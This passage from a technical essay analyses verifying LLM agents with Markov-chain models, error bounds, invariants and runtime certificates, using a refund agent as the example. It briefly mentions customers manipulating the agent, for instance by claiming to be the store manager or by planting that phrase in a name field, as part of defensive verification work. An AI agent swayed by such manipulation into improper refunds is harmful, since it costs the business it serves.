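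A fixed-size memory also doesn't make the agent forgetful. Yu and colleagues placed one group of key facts at the start of the text and the other at the end. At 448,000 tokens, MemAgent still answered 86% of the questions correctly, although the early facts had to survive about 90 rewrites of the memory. If correct answers required the early facts, each rewrite kept them with a probability of at least 99.8% on average. A false note that the model considered equally important would have a 50% chance of surviving about 400 rewrites. The verifier therefore needs the memory's content and cannot rely on its age, so the history windows and forgetting rates that help with some systems would be of little use here.

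Designers also disagree about whether a fixed-size memory is good enough. Yu and colleagues note that a model with too small a memory lacks information it needs. *Memex(RL)* (2026) calls truncation and running summaries "fundamentally lossy". Its agent keeps a short working context with an index and archives the full evidence outside that context, so it can fetch exact passages later. This improves the agent's success on long tasks, but it reintroduces a growing store.

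*MarkovSim* (Lei, Chen and Zhang, 2026) combines the two approaches in an agent that builds engineering simulations. Its execution stage moves between five states, such as generation, verification and refinement. Each time the agent newly enters one of the three working states, the program discards the conversation and builds a new context from the current step of the plan and an inventory of the simulation so far. The context stayed bounded in all 18 test runs, and 16 of them produced an acceptable answer.

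The five named states alone may not form a Markov chain, because the agent also writes every attempt and a diagnosis of each failure to disk, and reads these files when it needs them. In one run, a single step took four attempts. The diagnoses are meant to make later attempts more likely to succeed than the first, so one fixed probability of passing verification would probably be wrong. Adding an attempt counter to the five states would capture part of this effect, but not the content of the diagnoses, which can be very different in two runs that are both on their third attempt.

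## Whether a result on a bounded model holds beyond the bound

The web-research agent in the last section worked for up to 2,048 rounds, and a shop may leave a refund agent running for years. Testers usually watch much shorter runs. A model that fits fifty exchanges well may still be wrong about five thousand, and a claim about runs of every length is even less certain.

### How a small error grows

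The one-step error of a model, ε, is the largest total variation distance between the true and the modelled next-state distributions, over all states. Suppose we start the real system and the model in the same state and run them side by side. The two distributions differ by at most ε, so we can link the random draws in such a way that both move to the same state with probability at least 1 − ε. The two runs then stay together for k steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^k. As long as they are together, any claim about the run is true of both or of neither. The probability of a k-step property in the model therefore differs from its true probability by at most

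1 − (1 − ε)^k.

| Steps | Largest difference, ε = 0.001 | Largest difference, ε = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 0.095 | 0.010 |
| 1,000 | 0.63 | 0.095 |
| 10,000 | 0.99995 | 0.63 |

With ε = 0.001, the result is useful at 100 steps but worthless at 10,000. What counts as a step also matters. If 0.001 is the error per token, the limit reaches 0.39 after one 500-token reply.

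Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, prove this bound and show that no smaller one holds in general. Their example compares a state that never leads to failure with one that leads to failure with probability ε at every step. After k steps the gap between them is exactly 1 − (1 − ε)^k. They also describe the gap as a guessing game, in which an observer watches one run of a system chosen by coin toss and guesses which of the two it is. With ε = 0.001, the best observer is right at most 54.8% of the time after 100 steps, but may be right 99.998% of the time after 10,000.

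The bound is often too high because it allows for an error at every step. In the first section, the true chance of an improper refund at the start was 0.03 instead of the 0.01 in the table, so ε = 0.02. After ten exchanges the bound is 0.18, but the actual gap is 0.04. All the other rows are right, and a conversation spends two exchanges at the start on average. The two runs can diverge only during those exchanges, so the probability that they ever do is at most 2 × 0.02 = 0.04, however long the run is. A verifier who knows which rows are uncertain, and how often a run visits them, can therefore get a limit that does not grow with k. This requires the remaining rows to be exactly right, including those of the states that a run never leaves.

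Bian and Abate tested the k-step bound on a weather model in which the chance of rain depends on humidity, a continuous quantity. They divided humidity into 1,000 levels and calculated the probability of two consecutive rainy days within three days. The finite model gave 0.3654, with a stated error of at most 0.003, and the exact answer is 0.3658. Their theorem guarantees only 0.002 per step for 1,000 levels, or 0.006 over three days, but the actual error of about 0.0004 is far smaller than both 0.003 and 0.006. They could prove a value of ε because a formula gives the transition probabilities for every humidity, and nobody has such a formula for a language model.

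### When the grouped states are not Markov

The side-by-side argument requires the true next-state distribution to stay within ε of the model's row, whatever happened earlier in the run. When a model state stands for many real configurations, the next-state distribution from each one must be within ε of the row, not just the average over them.

The pooled chain for the refund agent with stale notes had an average error per step of zero, but its true ε was about 0.044, the gap between the pooled rate of 0.59% and the 5% rate for customers with a note. At 100 steps, that ε gives a bound of 0.99, so the theorem still holds but the bound is too loose to help the verifier.

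A fitted chain supplies only averages, but ε is a worst case, so to estimate it a tester would have to search within each state for the configurations that differ most from the state's row. Choosing a different row can sometimes reduce the error. *Approximate Abstractions of Markov Chains with Interval Decision Processes* (2018) notes that even when the labels fix the grouping, each group's representative can be chosen to minimize the one-step error. In the earlier example of a start state that mixes two kinds of customer, with risks of 0.03 and 0.005, a row copied from the first group is off by 0.025 for the second, while a row halfway between them is off by 0.0125 for each.

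Merging situations because they look alike can cause much larger errors. Suppose there are 101 situations, in which the chance of an improper refund at the next step is 0%, 1%, 2% and so on up to 100%. If we merge neighbouring situations because they differ by only one percentage point, all 101 end up in one state, which then covers both customers who always get the refund and customers who never do. Bian and Abate use a chain of this kind to argue against a weaker definition of approximate grouping in the literature. For any tolerance above zero, two starting states can satisfy that definition even though one is certain to reach the target within two steps and the other never reaches it.

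### A leak that the model leaves out

A result with no step limit can fail completely because of an error too small to notice. In the four-state chain, a conversation that reaches *refunded properly* stays there forever, so the chance of an improper refund from that state is zero. If the conversation actually stays open, and the agent has a one-in-a-million chance of refunding the same order again at each exchange, then the chance of an improper refund over an unlimited number of exchanges is one.

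| Exchanges after the proper refund | Chance of an improper refund in the model | True chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.001 |
| 100,000 | 0 | 0.095 |
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 0.63 |
| 10,000,000 | 0 | 0.99995 |
| no limit | 0 | 1 |

The figure for 1,000 exchanges changes by a thousandth, while the figure for unlimited exchanges changes from 0 to 1. The answer from the start of the conversation also changes, from 0.02 to 1. No single conversation lasts a million exchanges, but a deployment that handles 10,000 a day reaches a million in 100 days.

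Softmax and the fixed window make such leaks almost unavoidable in language models, because they keep the probability of writing any particular refund request above some tiny positive number. If the model samples from the full distribution, never stops, and the refund program accepts whatever it receives, an improper refund eventually happens with probability 1. The 0.02 in the four-state chain depends on assigning zero probability to transitions that are possible in the real system. Top-p sampling does set some probabilities to exactly zero, but a verifier does not know which ones.

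The total leak is limited if conversations end. If each exchange has a 1% chance of closing the conversation permanently, a leak of one in a million per exchange adds up to about one in 10,000 over the whole conversation. If a program closes every conversation after 50 exchanges, a claim about a run of any length is the same as a claim about 50 exchanges. Both arguments require that nothing carries over to the next conversation, but external memory is designed to carry information over.

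### A transition that never appears in the records

Testers can check a property with a step limit by watching runs, without knowing anything else about the system. Daca, Henzinger and colleagues explain in *Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties* (2015) why this fails for properties without a limit. In their example, a run either reaches a goal or gets stuck moving between two states, and the chance of reaching the goal is 0.5. If one of the two states had an exit to the goal, however improbable, the chance would be 1. A run that is still moving between the two states could have come from either system.

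They solve this by assuming a lower limit on every nonzero transition probability. If that limit is 0.01, seeing each of the two states about 500 times without an exit gives more than 99% confidence that no exit exists. *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (2019) also relies on this limit and calls it a relatively light assumption in many realistic scenarios, such as chemical reactions whose rates are known within bounds.

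Assuming a minimum probability for every possible transition is demanding for a language model. Top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.9 sets such a minimum for a single token. The sampler adds a token only while at least a tenth of the probability remains, and it always takes the most likely token left. With a vocabulary of 200,000, every token it keeps has a probability of at least 0.1/200,000, or 5 × 10^-7. But one exchange can take 200 tokens, and the minimum for a particular text of that length is about 10^-1,260. A minimum that small would require more observations than anyone could make.

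Even without a floor on transition probabilities, a record in which a transition never occurs can give an upper limit on its probability. Suppose the transition has probability p each time the system is in a certain state. The chance that it never occurs in N visits to that state is (1 − p)^N, which stays above 5% as long as p is below about 3/N, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. After 3,000 visits without the transition, a tester can say with 95% confidence that p is at most 0.001.

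N is the number of visits to the state, so 3,000 conversations that rarely reach it give a much weaker limit. The visits must also be independent and come from the same mix of customers, contexts and memories as the real deployment. If no customer in the records claims to be the store manager, the limit does not cover customers who do. Each missing transition also needs its own limit, and to be 95% confident about 100 of them at once, the tester has to use 7.6/N for each.

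The limit also weakens as the run gets longer. If the transition can happen at every step, its chance over k steps is at most about 3k/N, so showing that this chance is below 1% takes 300 times as many observed steps without the transition as there are steps in the run. A 50-step conversation requires 15,000 such steps, which are easy to collect, but an agent that works for 10,000 steps requires three million. No number is enough for an unlimited run, because if p is above zero, the chance approaches 1 as the run continues.

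Setting the unseen transition to zero is therefore wrong, but smoothing does not solve the problem. Suppose TraceToChain, the tool from *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, builds a model with a single working state from 1,000 recorded steps in that state, all from runs that hit a time limit before succeeding or failing. Its add-one smoothing gives success and failure a probability of 1/1,003 each, so the calculated chance of eventual success is exactly one half, which comes entirely from the smoothing rule. Without smoothing, the calculated chance would be 0.

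*Measuring the Unmeasurable* motivates its method with the example of a team that has measured a refund agent's success rate and wants to know its reliability under a larger step budget. A fitted chain can predict this only if the transition probabilities stay the same at later steps. If an agent succeeds with probability 0.02 and fails with probability 0.001 at every step, its eventual success rate is 95%. If its failure probability instead rises to 0.02 after step 50, because the context has become crowded, the eventual success rate is 80%, but no test on runs of up to 50 steps could detect the difference. The paper's tests compare a chain with recorded runs, so they can reveal drift only within those runs. The abrupt shifts in behaviour as examples accumulate in the context show that such a change could realistically happen.

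### Invariants that hold whatever the agent does

Some results extend to runs of any length. The strongest rely on invariants and use no probabilities. An invariant is a set of states that contains the starting state and that no possible transition leaves. If every state in the set is safe, the system stays safe forever, and proving this takes only one check of each type of transition.

For the refund agent, the invariant could be "every refund in the database belongs to an account with a completed identity check". It holds at the start, when there are no refunds. If the refund program refuses accounts without a completed check, and no program can delete a completed check, then every operation preserves the invariant. The proof needs no model of the agent's memory because it covers any request the language model could make at any time.

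The result holds beyond the bound only if the proof covers every way of changing the database. A new tool or an administrator's script that writes directly to the refund table would break this condition. The invariant's wording also matters. If the agent itself can mark an identity check as complete, a persuasive customer can still get a refund without violating the invariant.

Programs can also cap a risk that they cannot remove. Suppose the identity check wrongly accepts an impostor once in 10,000 attempts. With unlimited attempts, an impostor eventually succeeds. If the program allows a total of three attempts per account, the risk for each account is at most 3 in 10,000, however long the system runs. A language-model agent can meet both conditions, because they concern the ordinary software around the model.

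### Infinite models with a known truncation error

An agent whose memory grows without limit has infinitely many states, but some infinite chains can still be analysed with a finite calculation. In *Decisive Markov Chains*, Abdulla, Ben Henda and Mayr (2007) call a chain decisive for a target if, as in every finite chain, a run reaches with probability 1 either the target or a state from which it cannot reach the target.

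For such a chain they use a simple algorithm that explores all paths from the start, shortest first. It separately totals the probability of the paths that have reached the target and of those that no longer can, and it stops when the undecided remainder is smaller than the error we accept. On the refund chain, these totals are 0.01 and 0.49 after one exchange, which leaves 0.5 undecided. The second total includes every verified customer, since a verified customer never gets an improper refund in this model. After ten exchanges the remainder is about 0.001, and the probability of an improper refund lies between 0.01998 and 0.02096.

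The algorithm may never stop if the chain is not decisive. Suppose an agent has a list of unfinished tasks that starts with one task, and at each step grows by one with probability 0.6 or shrinks by one with probability 0.4. The list eventually becomes empty with probability 0.4/0.6, or two thirds. In the remaining third of runs, the list grows forever. It could still become empty from any length, so the algorithm can never rule that out, and the undecided probability never falls below one third.

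Abdulla and colleagues give two conditions that guarantee decisiveness. One is a finite attractor, a finite set of states that a run reaches with probability 1 from any state. Systems that send messages over unreliable channels have one, because each waiting message has a fixed chance of getting lost at every step, so long queues tend to shrink. An agent's memory could work the same way. Suppose the agent saves at most five notes per session, each of limited length, and the context manager then deletes each note with probability 0.1. Above about 45 notes, the store loses more than it gains on average, so it keeps returning to a moderate size. But the manager would have to be as likely to delete important notes as trivial ones, which few designers would accept.

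The other condition is that from every state the chance of ever reaching the target is either exactly zero or at least some fixed number α. Turing machines whose memory cells change at random meet this condition when the target depends only on the machine's control state. Language-model agents that improve over time may not meet it. For example, if the chance of an improper refund at the nth exchange is 0.01/n², the total risk over an endless run is about 1.6%. The risk from later exchanges approaches zero but never reaches it, so no fixed α exists, and the algorithm cannot rule out the target on any path.

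Even for a decisive chain, the algorithm must recognise the states that cannot reach the target. *Beyond Decisiveness of Infinite Markov Chains* (2024) points out that reachability must therefore be decidable. For an agent that can run arbitrary code, it is undecidable in general. The number of paths also grows as quickly as in LLMChecker's trees of likely text, so the method suits a chain over a few facts and a store but is infeasible at the level of tokens.

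### Limits on live data

Two results from database research determine whether a property holds on every run a system allows, regardless of how probable each run is.

Belardinelli, Lomuscio and Patrizi (2013), in *Verification of Agent-Based Artifact Systems*, consider agents that work on shared databases. The data values, such as customer names and order numbers, can come from an infinite set, so there are infinitely many states. They require that no state contains more than b different values. A state may drop old values and take in new ones forever. Actions must also be independent of the data, so that copying an order number works in the same way for every order number. A finite model then gives the same answers if it has at least

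b + c + n

values, where c is the number of constants that the rules mention by name and n is the largest number of values that the agents' actions can involve at once. If the refund desk has at most three open cases, each with a customer, an order and an amount, then b is 9. With two constants and actions that involve three values, 14 stand-in values are enough for a shop with millions of customers.

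This covers properties that describe one moment at a time, such as "every refunded customer in the database is marked as verified". Properties that follow the same customer over time need a stronger condition, which Belardinelli and colleagues call uniformity. It requires that consistently renaming the values throughout a possible step gives another possible step. Checking the properties is EXPSPACE-complete, so even the finite problem can be very hard.

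A language model that reads the records does not treat data this way. A customer whose name field contains "store manager" may get a different reply than a customer named Smith. The framework would treat a saved note as a single value that the system can copy or compare but not read, whereas the agent reads the note and acts on its content. An engineer can restore the condition by replacing every value with a placeholder, such as "customer 1", before the text reaches the model. If placeholders are not used, a tester can check how well an agent meets the condition by renaming the customers in recorded conversations and comparing the agent's actions.

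Abdulla, Aiswarya and colleagues (2016), in *Recency-Bounded Verification of Dynamic Database-Driven Systems*, let the database grow without limit but restrict how actions can change it. An action may modify only the b most recent elements, although the rule that permits the action can depend on the whole database. The restriction makes a wide range of properties decidable, whereas without it even whether a system can ever reach a given condition is undecidable.

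One example is an agency that takes restaurant bookings. When a better offer arrives, an agent puts the current one on hold and returns to it later, so the newest offers always come first. Closed bookings stay in the database, where the system can count them to decide whether someone is a gold customer, but nobody changes them. If the number of guests per booking is also limited, one can calculate a bound b that covers everything the agency will ever do, so the result is exact. Otherwise the check covers only the runs that stay within the bound. Any fault it finds is real, but it may miss faults in other runs.

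A refund agent that works on new orders and only consults old ones could meet this condition. It would violate the condition if a customer asked for a refund on a two-year-old order, because it would have to modify an old record. The refund program can enforce the rule by rejecting such requests or passing them to staff. As with invariants, the verifier would assume the language model could choose any permitted action. The guarantee would cover the program and the database with any language model, but it would not give the probability of what a particular model will do.

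### Questions with no general method

Testers often check small versions of a system and expect larger ones to behave the same way. Each size is a finite system that a model checker could in principle handle, but Krzysztof Apt and Dexter Kozen showed in *Limits for automatic verification of finite-state concurrent systems* (1986) that no general method can prove a result for every size. Apt recalls the paper in *Two three pages papers* (2012).

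The halting argument from the last section shows why a result on a bounded model need not hold beyond the bound. Suppose the agent that simulates a Turing machine has a version for each n, which can store n notes and stops if it runs out of room. All of these versions are safe if and only if the machine never halts. Checking the versions with up to 20 notes does not settle whether the version with 21 is safe. The same applies to context length, because the shortest input that triggers a fault can be doubly exponentially long.

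The question is easier for some families of models. Esparza's *Keeping a Crowd Safe* surveys programs made of arbitrarily many identical copies of one finite-state component, where the copies have no identities. It discusses how hard it is to decide whether any copy can ever reach an unsafe state. A system that runs many copies of the same agent is similar as long as the copies are interchangeable, which they are not if they build up separate memories.

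Hidden information causes difficulties even in a single finite model, such as the POMDP that a customer of the refund agent faces. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved in 1999 that, if the number of steps is unlimited, no general method can decide whether the decision-maker in a POMDP has a strategy that succeeds with more than a given probability. This holds even when the model has finitely many states, actions and observations, because a strategy can depend on histories of any length.

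With a limit of 50 exchanges and a finite list of possible messages, there are finitely many strategies, so the question is decidable, though answering it usually takes a lot of computation. We can get an upper limit for runs of any length with little computation by letting the customer see the hidden state, which cannot make them less successful, and solving the ordinary MDP. In the first section this gave 0.10 for the customer who always pleads. If the MDP describes the agent correctly, no customer who sees only the replies can do better than that.

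### What a certificate should contain

A certificate gives a result and the conditions under which it holds. Agarwal and colleagues propose a statistical test as a "certificate of abstraction". The test uses samples of a model's output to check whether the output distribution is within a tolerance of some weighted automaton's, so that engineers can reason about the automaton instead. In the paper's measure of distance, a tolerance of 0.1 allows an error of five percentage points in the probability of any event, which is more than the refund agent's entire failure rate of 2%. A new prompt also produces a new distribution, which the test has not sampled.

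For an agent, the conditions matter as much as the number. Suppose testers run 10,000 independent conversations with the refund agent and count 200 improper refunds. The rate is then 2%, with a 95% interval from 1.7% to 2.3%. A useful certificate would add the following:

| Condition | Example for the refund agent | Event that should void the result |
|---|---|---|
| horizon | at most 50 exchanges | the 51st exchange |
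| context window | 32,000 tokens, with the oldest text deleted first | a new window size, or summaries in place of deletion |
| context lengths sampled | 500 to 20,000 tokens | a longer context, such as one with a long pasted document |
| memory contents | an empty store, or notes of six listed types | a note of any other type |
| customers | ordinary shoppers from March to May | a new tactic that spreads among customers |
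| software | model version, sampling settings, instructions and tools | a change to any of these |
| evidence | the number of visits to each state, and the transitions that never appeared | a state or transition missing from the records |

The certificate should list the window size separately from the range of lengths sampled, because an agent with a 32,000-token window may have been tested only on conversations shorter than 20,000 tokens. It should also give the distribution of lengths. If only a handful of the 10,000 conversations went past 15,000 tokens, the 2% figure is very weak evidence about long ones.

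Ordinary software can detect most of these events. It can count exchanges and tokens, and pass a conversation to a staff member when it reaches a limit. The limits then become part of the system, and the result still applies to every conversation that the agent handles alone.

A memory write needs more care because it takes effect later. If the agent saves an unfamiliar note on Monday, the test result can still hold that day, but once a later session reads the note, the agent is in a state that the testers did not sample. The simplest response is to quarantine such notes until someone has repeated the tests with them in the store. That is practical when the rate being tested is 2%. For an event that should happen less than once in 100,000 conversations, the tester would need about 300,000 conversations without that event to confirm that a single note does not raise the risk.

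A change in customers' tactics is the hardest to detect, since nothing in the software has changed. An MDP helps only if its list of actions includes the new tactic. Monitoring the rate of improper refunds would reveal a change after some losses. If the rate rose from 2% to 4%, about a thousand conversations would usually be enough to detect the increase.

A new model version makes the 2% figure obsolete, because every transition probability may have changed. But the proof that the refund program rejects unverified accounts still holds, and it needs rechecking only if someone changes that program, the database or the tools that can write to it.
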